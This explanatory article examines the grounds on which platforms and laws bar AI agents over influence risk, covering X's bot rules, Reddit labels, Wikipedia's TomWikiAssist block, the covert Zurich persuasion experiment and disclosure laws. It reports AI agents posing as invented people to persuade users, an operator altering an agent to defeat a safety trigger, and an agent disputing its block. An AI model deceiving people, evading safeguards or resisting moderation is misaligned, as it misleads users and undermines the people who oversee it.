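# Criteria for Barring AI Agents from Platforms and Networks over Influence Risk

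## What it means to bar an AI agent, and on what grounds

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and can act on other services, for instance by posting, replying or buying things. Social platforms, online shops, courts and network companies now bar some agents or limit what they may do. They do this partly because of influence risk, the chance that an agent will change people's beliefs or behavior in a harmful or illegitimate way. Often they have other reasons, such as spam, security or lost sales, but the resulting rules still determine which agents may address the public.

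Exclusion means any measure that keeps an agent out of a service or network, from refused registration to a permanent ban. The ground of a rule is the fact about an agent that counts under the rule as the reason to exclude it.

### Agents, operators and providers

A conventional bot, such as one that posts earthquake readings, follows a script that fixes every action in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to choose its actions, their order and their number as it works. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore take different paths. This makes rules harder to write, because one clean test run proves little about the next.

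Agency also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They warn that applying identical standards to very different agents will produce either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of products on the market at the end of 2025, sets a firmer cutoff. Among other things, a system had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to other programs) on its own and to change things on a computer as well as converse. The index covers thirty products: twelve chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents.

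An agent's operator is the person or organization that runs it and is responsible for it. Its provider is the company that supplies the model or agent product the operator uses. One agent can have several providers. For example, when a shop sets up a customer-service agent with HubSpot's Breeze, the shop is the operator, HubSpot supplies the agent builder, and OpenAI supplies the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues point out that in such arrangements neither the platform nor the business can fully see or control what the other contributes, which matters when someone has to be held responsible for a post.

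### How an agent gets onto a platform

The official route is an application programming interface (API), a channel that a platform maintains for software. The platform issues credentials to each program that uses the API, so it knows that it is dealing with a machine and can cut off that program's access.

An agent can also work through a web browser, reading pages and clicking buttons as a person would. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next click. The website receives requests only from the user's own computer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes other agents that take over a browser in which the user has already logged in, or use login cookies that the user hands over. Either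 way, the agent acts through an ordinary account. That account may belong to a real user, or the operator may have opened it for the agent by signing up as if for a person.

Platforms struggle to tell this traffic from human traffic. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the thirty products publish stable technical identifiers that let websites recognize them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so that sites can verify their origin. For twenty-one products, the researchers found no documentation that users or third parties are told by default that they are dealing with an AI. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented.

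### Three deployments

An assistant may act in its user's own account at the user's request. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned such an assistant. Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet assistant shopped in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and against Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the assistant, whether or not customers had let it in. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on August 4. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the court reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court regarded the assistant, "however advanced," as a tool and not a person, according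 to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The decision is narrow. Amazon can still sue for breach of its terms of service, and the judges acknowledged that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose provider contacts the website directly. The case also concerned shopping. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an authorized agent in their place. That argument is strong for agents that shop but weaker for agents that write posts, because the readers of those posts have not delegated anything.

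A declared bot has its own account and is disclosed as automated. Bots that post weather and disaster alerts are standard examples. Under X's *Developer Guidelines*, such a bot must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to a human-managed account. If an AI model writes the bot's replies, the operator must get X's approval first, even when the replies are helpful.

A covert persona is an account that an agent runs while posing as a human or hiding who is behind it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) are most worried about groups of AI-controlled personas that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared objective in varied voices, adapt to responses and need little human oversight. They distinguish these from personal AI tools that disclose themselves, impersonate nobody and might help people with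 little time or a weak command of the language take part in public life.

Covertness and autonomy are separate, but rules tend to treat them as one. In *The Influence Evolution*, Muñoz and Pericàs Riera (2025) sort artificial personalities by how far humans control them and how open that control is. One of their cases is Aitana López, a synthetic character presented as a fitness enthusiast from Barcelona, with hundreds of thousands of followers. Agency staff design and manage everything the character does. A rule against AI-generated people who pass as real would apply to the account, even though no AI agent runs it.

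One clause can just as easily cover all three deployments. X's *About automated account labels* defines an automated account as one that performs programmed actions through X's API. Automation by any other route brings permanent suspension. That penalty applies to a covert persona that posts through a browser, and also to an assistant that uses a browser to post a birthday greeting its user dictated. The assistant's operator cannot avoid the penalty by disclosing the automation, because the label is only for accounts that use the API. More broadly, Pattison and colleagues find that platforms' rules and practices draw few distinctions between "malicious bots" and agents acting with a user's express authority.

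### Who excludes, and what they exclude

Platforms do most of the excluding, through their terms of service and technical controls. States can exclude agents by statute or court order, as the district court did for Amazon. Network companies can also exclude them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, offers a free tool called Turnstile that site owners use to keep automated visitors out, so its judgment about what counts as a bot can take effect on many sites at once. Protocol communities, meaning the people who maintain a shared technical standard or the servers that run on it, have less formal means. The robots.txt convention, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors should leave alone, depends on voluntary compliance, and agents working on a user's behalf often ignore it. On Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, the administrators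 of one server can block all contact with another.

The target varies as much as the excluder. A platform can close one account, block one agent wherever it appears, or shut out an operator and every account that operator runs. It can also bar a whole service, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet's assistant. In principle it can bar a model, but that would be the least selective choice. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a ban on any one family would affect many operators with nothing else in common.

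### Measures from mild to severe

1. A label leaves the account alone and informs its readers. X's label also connects the bot to the human-run account that manages it.
2. Reduced reach keeps the account open but shows its posts to fewer people. Under X's *Automation rules*, the company may filter an offending account's posts out of search results.
3. A rate limit, or a similar cap, restricts how often or to whom an agent may speak. X allows a bot one reply per interaction. Since February 2026 it has also blocked automated replies through its API unless the author of the original post mentioned or quoted the account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026).
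4. An identity challenge makes the account holder prove something before going on. In October 2026 X began asking accounts with "automated-looking activity" to pass a liveness check, a test that a real person is present, as MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reported.
5. Suspension closes the account for a time, or until the operator puts something right.
6. A ban closes it for good. Platforms' vocabulary is loose on this point, and what X calls "permanent suspension" is a ban.
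7. A legal block adds the force of the state. The injunction against Perplexity was one, and a company that ignores such an order risks penalties for contempt of court.

Labels, reduced reach and rate limits restrict an agent without excluding it. An identity challenge is a borderline case, because it only inconveniences a person but excludes an agent that has no human available to complete it. The order is only a rough guide to how severely a measure affects an agent. For example, an agent built solely to answer strangers' posts loses its entire function under X's reply rule, although its account stays open.

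Platforms also use one measure to enforce another. When Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026, it said the label would not affect how widely its algorithm distributed a profile. By September it had renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and begun to limit the reach of accounts that feature an AI-generated person without it. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) describes this change. The company now treats these unlabeled profiles as "non-recommendable," as quoted in MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

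### The four grounds

Four facts about an agent can be the reason for any of these measures. One involves manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's ability to decide for themselves rather than by giving reasons. Another involves radicalization, the process by which a person comes to accept extremist beliefs, or to support or commit violence for them. The examples in the table are invented.

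| Ground | The fact that counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software runs the account, whatever it posts | A labeled bot posts tide times for a fishing harbor on a forum that admits only humans |
| Concealment | The agent hides that it is an AI, or who runs it | An agent posing as a retired nurse gives sound advice on roses in a gardening group |
| Conduct | The agent has manipulated or radicalized people | A labeled companion bot persuades lonely users that their families have betrayed them, then steers them to a violent movement's channel |
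| Prediction | Someone judges the agent likely to manipulate or radicalize, before it has done so | A campaign agent has not posted yet, but in tests it tried to frighten hesitant voters, and the platform refuses to register it |

A platform can bar the false nurse for concealment but not for conduct, because its advice is good and nobody's judgment has suffered. The companion bot can be barred for conduct but not for concealment, because its label is accurate and its operator is known. A rule that requires only disclosure would therefore leave it running. If the nurse's operator admits the deception and adds a label, the concealment ground no longer applies, and the agent may stay in the gardening group but not on the forum that admits only humans.

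Automation is the only ground that applies to every agent in the table, so it appeals to platforms that must act quickly, but it is a blunt response to influence risk. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, defending the step by saying that the platform's core value is "an authentic pulse on humanity." That reason applies equally to accurate and deceitful chatbots. A month later X reported a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, about 200 of them had posted against AI data centers. That is one account in a thousand, so those posts cannot be what the network had in common. "Bot" in such reports can also mean a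 simple script, so the 200,000 figure is not a count of AI agents.

Each ground requires a different kind of proof. Technical traces can reveal automation, though less reliably now that agents work through ordinary browsers. Proving concealment requires comparing how an account is presented with who actually runs it. Barring an agent for its conduct requires evidence of what it did to people, and a prediction is only as reliable as the test or track record behind it. Mistakes also do more harm as the measures become more severe, from a misplaced label to the loss of an account that a person has used for years. Anyone writing such a rule therefore has to decide which ground, on what evidence, justifies which measure.

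## Barring agents for being automated, or for hiding it

Platforms often use a single rule to bar both running an account with software and hiding that software runs it. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the policy under which the company removes fake accounts, lists "unauthorized automation" alongside fake personas and impersonation. The same list therefore covers a weather bot whose developer skipped a step in the paperwork and a swindler using a stolen photograph. The arguments for barring automation differ from those for barring concealment, and they have different weaknesses.

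### What X announced and what X wrote

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that accounts with no human at the screen faced suspension. Taken literally, this makes automation alone grounds for suspension, even if the account is labeled, serves a useful purpose or has a harmless record.

X's written rules are much more permissive. The company revised its *Automation rules* in April, two months after Bier's announcement, and still encourages developers to "automatically broadcast helpful information in posts." X permits automated posts for entertainment, information or novelty. One of its examples is a set of accounts that post, without anyone tapping a screen, whenever the Hubble Space Telescope passes over San Francisco or Hong Kong.

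| Account | Under the February announcement | Under the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| A weather bot that posts through X's official channel for software (its API) | Faces suspension | Permitted |
| An AI bot that answers people who mention it | Faces suspension | Permitted with X's prior written approval |
| A bot that replies to every post containing a keyword | Faces suspension | Prohibited as unsolicited contact |
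| A script that operates X's website through a browser | Faces suspension | Prohibited, with permanent suspension possible |

The disagreement affects only the top two rows, but those rows cover the agents that follow the rules. The written text is later and more detailed than the announcement, and Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026) reported that Bier stepped down in August. Even so, an operator who had heard the announcement could not safely rely on the written permission.

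X's documents are also inconsistent about labels. According to the help page *About automated account labels*, the automation rules require bots to display a label, but the same page describes the label as a feature for accounts that accept an invitation to a test group. The April automation rules contain no labeling requirement, only a general instruction not to "surprise or mislead users," so an operator could read them in full and still run an unlabeled bot. The requirement appears in the separate *Developer Guidelines*, where X also forbids bots to impersonate humans, even after it has approved their AI-generated replies.

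X's technical limit, which allows automated replies only to users who have mentioned or quoted the account, is narrower than Bier's announcement. It applies to the plans that developers buy online without a sales contract, according to the February 23 entry in X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog. Enterprise customers are exempt, and so are apps that X classes as public utilities, PiunikaWeb reported. Automated posts that are not replies can continue. In April X set prices of one cent for a reply invited by a mention or quote, one and a half cents for an ordinary post and twenty cents for a post with a link. It also removed automated follows, likes and quote posts from the same plans.

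These measures make unrequested contact and high volume harder or more expensive, but they barely affect the telescope bot. They also don't fully match the written rules. Under the *Automation rules*, a user can agree to an automated response by reposting a message that invites one. A repost is neither a mention nor a quote, so the technical block may stop an operator on an ordinary plan from replying even with the consent the rules require. The block does not apply to large customers, though they must still obey the written ban on unsolicited replies.

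Since July 2025, X has even allowed AI systems to draft Community Notes, the short, influential corrections and additions that appear beneath other people's posts. These "AI Note Writers" must first register and gain approval. X therefore does not object to all software that addresses the public, whatever the February announcement meant. Its practice is closer to a licensing system, in which software may address the public if X knows about it and has agreed to the use.

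In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Its rules already prohibited automated replies posted without its approval. Bier objected to AI that engages with users "without a human in the loop." A day later he said that most of the accounts had been posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes his estimate that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive. By X's own account, its biggest publicized removal of AI accounts was an operation against spam, so it offers little evidence about how many agents were trying to change anyone's politics. The filters X uses for this work also make mistakes. In March they tagged some legitimate accounts as spam, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026).

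### TomWikiAssist

Volunteers write and enforce Wikipedia's rules, and the site has no product chief or advertising revenue to protect. In March 2026, the volunteers had to deal with an agent that argued back. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of the incident.

In the first week of March, a new account, TomWikiAssist, began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets that The Wikipedian judged a competent summary, formatted well enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6.

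The account soon replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. Without anyone asking, it added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude-based systems, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account for operating as a bot without approval.

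Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, and TomWikiAssist answered at length a day later, also giving the full name of its supposed operator. This created a new problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's identity, and nobody could tell whether the name was correct or who had disclosed it.

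An editor tried the character string again, but it did not work. The editor later found evidence in the project's public code history that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. Meanwhile, the agent posted a complaint headed "Conduct concerns." It cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and objected that an editor had called it a "clanker" and that the string interfered with a contributor. It could not file the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. It then lost the ability to edit its own talk page as well.

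The agent continued its protest on a blog, where it called the block itself "fair" but the questioning hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint that editors had interrogated it about "whether I was real enough to have made those choices." The agent also posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent gave it sympathetic advice.

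The case involves two Wikipedia rules that commentators tend to treat as one. The bot-approval rule, which concerns who or what is editing, requires operators to describe a bot's task to a group of volunteers and get their approval before running it, even if the bot only repairs broken links. The rule on AI-written text applies to article content, whoever submits it. When TomWikiAssist began, a guideline already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch. Later in March, English Wikipedia adopted a broader rule against using them to generate or rewrite article content, with limited exceptions for copyediting one's own prose and for translation.

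A volunteer who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph breaks the text rule but needs no bot approval, while an unapproved program that only corrects dates breaks the approval rule without generating any prose. TomWikiAssist broke both rules, since it had no approval and had written new articles, but the broader text rule came too late to be the reason for its block. The block did not rest on evidence of influence either, since nobody had to show that its edits had misled a reader about forecasting or AI safety.

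Editors disagreed about how well the old rules fit agents. Some thought an existing provision on "bot-like editing" covered them, whatever technology they used. Others pointed out that Wikipedia had built its defenses against fast, high-volume bots, whereas TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which routed its traffic through home internet connections, ignored warnings and never volunteered what it was. Editors blocked that account too, but had to do so on suspicion.

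### The argument for barring automation

Defenders of an automation ground can build their case from premises that platforms have stated publicly.

1. The service exists so that people can hear from other people.
2. Software can post at a volume and price that no person can match, so a tolerated minority of bots can crowd out the human users.
3. A platform can establish that an account is automated without judging its opinions.
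4. A platform may therefore exclude automated accounts as a class.

The premise that software has no place in a community is true of some communities and false of others. A bereavement forum has good reason to admit only people. X cites vaccine-appointment bots and disaster warnings as automated accounts that readers might want, so it cannot consistently hold that premise about its own network. Each community has to decide for itself whether to admit automated accounts, and a general network like X contains thousands of communities with different answers.

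The concern about volume has the best evidence. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day (PPC Land, 2026), and bot-driven spam brought down a relaunch of the link-sharing site Digg, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. But a platform can limit volume directly. A cap of one reply per interaction, or a price of twenty cents per link, reduces spam without excluding a bot that posts twice a day. Concern about volume therefore doesn't justify a total ban, which requires the further claim that even a slow, useful, honest agent does harm.

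The most attractive part of this criterion is its claim to neutrality. A moderator who asks only whether software runs an account does not have to decide whether a post about immigration is manipulative. That is valuable to a company that governments and users constantly accuse of bias. But the platform has to be able to tell which accounts are automated. One Wikipedia editor observed that editors would respond the same way to an AI agent and to a person pretending to be one, because they cannot tell them apart. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the humanness test that X introduced in October. By introducing it, X conceded that behavior alone does not show whether an account is automated.

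"Automated" is also a less clear category than the argument requires. A human moderator on Reddit may use a Python script for repetitive chores but write every comment by hand. PPC Land reports that such an account could receive Reddit's bot label if it shows signs of automation. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, acknowledged the gray area and indicated that the company would try to separate fully automated accounts from those that a person meaningfully controls. A platform that makes this distinction no longer has a simple test, because it must decide how much human control is enough.

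The most serious defect of barring agents for being automated is that it gives operators a reason to hide them. Suppose an account is worth *V* to its operator and the platform catches a hidden agent with probability *p*. If the platform bars every agent it knows about, an operator who declares the agent gets nothing, while one who hides it can expect (1 − *p*)*V*, so hiding is the better choice unless detection is certain. Now suppose the platform bars only hidden agents and admits declared ones with restrictions, such as reduced reach, that lower the account's value by *c*. Declaring is then worth *V* − *c*, which is more than hiding yields whenever *c* is less than *pV*. With invented figures of *V* = 100 and *p* = 0.6, hiding yields 40 under either rule. Declaring yields nothing under the total ban, but 70 under the more lenient rule if *c* is 30. If *c* is 70, declaring yields only 30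 and the operator is again better off hiding.

Real operators differ from this sketch in both directions. Some will comply out of principle or fear of a lawsuit. Others lose very little when a platform closes an account, because they open another. Bier described one spammer who had changed methods forty times in six months. A strict ban therefore mostly removes operators who would have obeyed a labeling rule, and leaves those who routinely replace banned accounts. TomWikiAssist fits this pattern in part. Its prose had already made editors suspicious, but its statement confirmed their suspicion, which gives the next operator an obvious reason to configure an agent to say nothing.

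Barring agents for being automated is therefore reasonable for a small community that wants only human members and says so. It is a poor response to influence risk on a general platform because it excludes harmless agents like the telescope bot along with propagandists, and favors propagandists who don't disclose that they are automated.

### Rules against hiding

Reddit instead gives an [App] label to accounts that use automation in permitted ways, and developers can register their bots to get it. Huffman published a post on March 25, 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)." He wrote, as quoted by Social Media Today, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine." That would be false for the moderator with the Python script, and readers will discount a label that sometimes marks people.

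Reddit may require accounts that look automated but carry no label to confirm that a human is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. Huffman promised that these checks would be rare and would not apply to most users. The company started with passkeys and Face ID, which require someone to physically act on a device. A passkey does not reveal the user's name, but it also cannot show whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one. Reddit was considering services such as World ID, which scans a person's face or eyes to confirm that they are a distinct individual without telling Reddit who they are. Huffman called government ID the least private and least preferred method, to be used only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

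Reddit did not restrict AI-written text. Huffman described writing with AI as "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and focused the company's effort on making sure that a person was behind each account. Individual communities can still set stricter standards for text. Wikipedia's later March rule takes nearly the opposite approach and applies to AI-written text even when a person submits it. The difference makes sense because readers come to Reddit for people's views and experiences, but to Wikipedia for accurate articles whose authors they seldom know.

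X's authenticity policy prohibits using "manufactured identities" for disruptive or deceptive behavior, and gives AI-generated profile photos and misleading biographies as examples. It does not require people to display their real identity, and one person may hold up to ten accounts for different purposes, so a pseudonym by itself breaks no rule. X permanently suspends accounts as soon as it detects severe violations. For a first or isolated offense, it may just delete posts or temporarily lock the account. Users can appeal if they think X made a mistake.

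X requires a bot's profile to name its operator, a stricter duty than it places on people who run their own accounts, who can use pseudonyms. X can defend the difference because one operator can run many bots, and readers have no other way to see the connection. The rule is harder to defend when a dissident runs a single bot that republishes censored news and would be in danger if named. The requirement to link the bot to a human-managed account might serve the same purpose at less risk, since that account could be pseudonymous.

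Instagram's labeling rule applies to profiles that show an invented person. Clarke reported that the company tightened the rule in September after users complained about profiles that had seemed to show real people. A human team that manages a synthetic model must therefore use the label, while an agent that posts only landscape photographs falls outside this rule. The penalty is only reduced reach, which is fitting because the operator can correct the fault in a minute.

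### The Zurich experiment

The best-known test of these rules took place between November 2024 and March 2025, before most of them existed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to the author of a reply that changes their mind at least in part, and the researchers used these deltas to measure persuasion.

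The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. In the generic version, the model received only the post. In the personalized version, another model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political leaning from their posting history. In the community-aligned version, the researchers had trained the model on comments that had won deltas. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content before it was posted.

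The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that personalized replies earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%. The human baseline was about 3%, so the AI accounts earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The draft also noted that no user had said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

These figures show that hidden AI accounts could do well in a real forum, but they are weak evidence for the exact size of the advantage. The researchers did not randomly assign the human comments, which came from whoever chose to reply, with as much or as little effort as they liked. Users also award deltas publicly, partly out of courtesy and partly to report that they changed their minds. Personalization added only one percentage point, which is evidence against the more alarming explanation that the accounts succeeded by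 exploiting what they had inferred about each target.

In some comments, the accounts also posed as people with invented histories, including a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counselor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A counselor's experience gives readers a reason to listen, but here the experience was made up. The experiment did not test the same accounts with an AI label, so it cannot show how much of their success depended on readers believing they were human.

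The forum's moderators learned of the study only when the researchers disclosed it to them in March 2025, and the moderators made it public in April. Their main objection was that nobody had consented. Members had come to discuss their views with people, and some had discussed painful subjects with a machine that claimed to share their experience. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The moderators also argued that the deception was unnecessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members. The researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

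The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that society needed to know what covert AI could do before malicious actors did it. A university ethics committee had advised the team before the study to inform participants as far as possible and to comply with the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

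The experiment is hard to bar under any rule based on automation, because a person approved every comment. Bier's stated reason for the July removals would therefore not have applied. Reddit's newer human check might also have missed the accounts, because a researcher could have completed a Face ID prompt. Such a check establishes that a person is present, but the problem here was that the person on the profile did not exist. The concealment ground covers that problem, and it would have applied even if every comment had been true and kind.

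### Disclosure laws

Legislators have mostly chosen concealment, rather than automation itself, as the ground for barring agents. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It took effect on August 2, 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

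Article 50 has a separate clause for anyone who uses AI to write text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. They must disclose the AI's role unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A covert operator with a reviewer on staff would try to use that exception. The exception was written with newspapers in mind, whose readers can see who is responsible. It fits a false persona poorly because readers have nobody to hold responsible, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

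California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the operator intends to deceive them about the communication's content to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot does not violate the law. "Bot" means an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an account with a diligent human reviewer may fall outside the definition.

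California's law would probably not have covered the Zurich accounts, even if every forum member had lived in the state, because the accounts sold nothing and did not campaign for a candidate. It would probably also not cover an agent that spent a year turning people against vaccination without mentioning a product or a ballot. Narrow drafting makes sense in the United States, where the First Amendment protects a good deal of anonymous and even false speech. But it means the law covers the most familiar frauds and leaves slower influence to the platforms.

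Each law puts a duty on the people who make or run the system, but neither orders a platform to ban anyone. A platform that wants to exclude an undisclosed agent still has to rely on its own terms of service. That may be sensible, because a missing notice can be an oversight, and a legal duty to close the account at once would exclude agents even when a label would fix the problem.

### The argument for barring concealment

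People judge what they read partly by who wrote it and how many others agree. They trust a nurse's recommendation because a nurse has treated patients, and they give weight to a view shared by twenty neighbors because twenty people hold it. Someone who hides an agent behind a persona gives readers false evidence about both. Readers would object if they knew, as the members of r/changemyview did when they found out. A notice that an account is automated is a small burden on an honest operator. If all this is right, a platform may require the notice and exclude an agent whose operator refuses to give it.

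The argument against false profiles holds even when the advice is good, which makes it stronger than an argument from harm. If an agent posing as a nurse gives sound tips on growing roses, the advice does no harm, but the reader has still formed a belief about a person based on a fabrication. The argument also needs no theory of which opinions are dangerous, because a moderator can compare the profile with the facts about who runs it without relying on their own politics.

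The claim that giving notice burdens operators little deserves the most scrutiny. It was plausible when Instagram promised in May that its label would not affect distribution. It is less plausible where a label brings tighter limits on replies or makes an account an easy target for hostile reports. Each extra burden on labeled agents increases *c* in the calculation above and gives operators another reason to hide that their agents are automated. A platform that wants disclosure has to keep these burdens tolerable, even just after a spam wave, when this is easy to forget.

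Another objection is that disclosure rules hold agents to a stricter standard than people, who use pseudonyms, hire ghostwriters and let press officers post in their names. Platforms tolerate most of this. The best answer is that one operator can multiply agents almost without limit. A senator's ghostwriter speaks for one person, but a hundred personas with separate names and memories make one operator's opinion look like a hundred separate opinions. This justifies requiring a notice that the account is an agent and some link between accounts with the same operator. It gives much weaker support to publishing the operator's name.

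Disclosure rules can also permit harmful agents. A companion bot that turns lonely users against their families satisfies every rule in this group if it is labeled as a bot. How much this matters depends on whether the label itself protects those users.

### Whether a label weakens persuasion

In a 2023 study of pro-vaccination messages, Karinshak and colleagues found that people preferred messages attributed to human sources over those attributed to AI. This gave reason to expect that labeling a message as AI-generated would make it less persuasive. But people can dislike a source and still be persuaded by its argument, and later experiments measured persuasion.

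Gallegos and colleagues reported the most direct test in 2025, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it. Inattention does not explain this result, because more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

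Boissin and colleagues, also in 2025, found a similar result for conversations. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief with a language model that argued against it using facts. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. Confidence in the belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The persuasion was benign, since the model was correcting errors, but the result gives little reason to expect an AI label to weaken bad arguments that sound just as convincing.

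Both experiments used an honest general label and a single encounter. Neither compared an account with an invented biography to the same account without one, though disclosure ought to matter most when the biography is invented. "As a trauma counselor, I have seen this many times" loses its force once the reader knows that no counselor exists. The experiments also did not test labels on groups of accounts that agree with each other. Twenty labeled accounts in agreement should look less like a public consensus than twenty apparent strangers, even if each argument is just as persuasive. These effects are plausible, but a platform cannot claim them as established benefits until somebody measures them.

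A platform can therefore defend a labeling rule on the grounds that readers are entitled to know when an agent is automated, and exclude agents whose operators persistently break it. It cannot present the label as a safeguard against persuasion by argument, because people who read and believed the label changed their minds just as much. To deal with an openly labeled agent that tries to frighten or isolate people, the platform needs a separate rule about how agents treat the people they talk to.

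## Barring agents for manipulating or radicalizing people

A platform that wants to bar a labeled companion bot for turning lonely users against their families has to rely on a rule about conduct. Such a rule addresses the harm directly, but it is much harder to apply than a rule about automation or concealment. People disagree about what manipulation is, and a user who changes their mind after talking to an agent may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than manipulated.

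### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves them to weigh them. Deception deliberately gives someone a false belief. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through a threat, as when a blackmailer demands money to keep photographs private. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide. It often involves deception but doesn't have to. For example, a salesman can manipulate an exhausted customer without lying by keeping them in the showroom until midnight.

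Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, groups their answers by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Cass Sunstein defends a version of the bypassed-reason account in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016). On his view, an attempt to influence someone is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. An image that flashes by too fast to notice is a clear case. The word "sufficiently" causes difficulty, because a warm tone of voice or a flattering photograph also influences people without much reflection on their part, and few would call either one manipulative.

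*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards, for example by stirring up fear of something the manipulator knows to be harmless. This explains why a sincere alarmist is not a manipulator. The account is hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear whether they have standards of their own. A platform can ask what the operator knew, but the operator may never have noticed a trick the agent picked up in training.

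Pressure accounts of manipulation include guilt trips, sulking and nagging that fall short of coercion. They cover much of what people complain about in families and offices, but they also risk covering ordinary incentives, such as a discount that ends on Friday.

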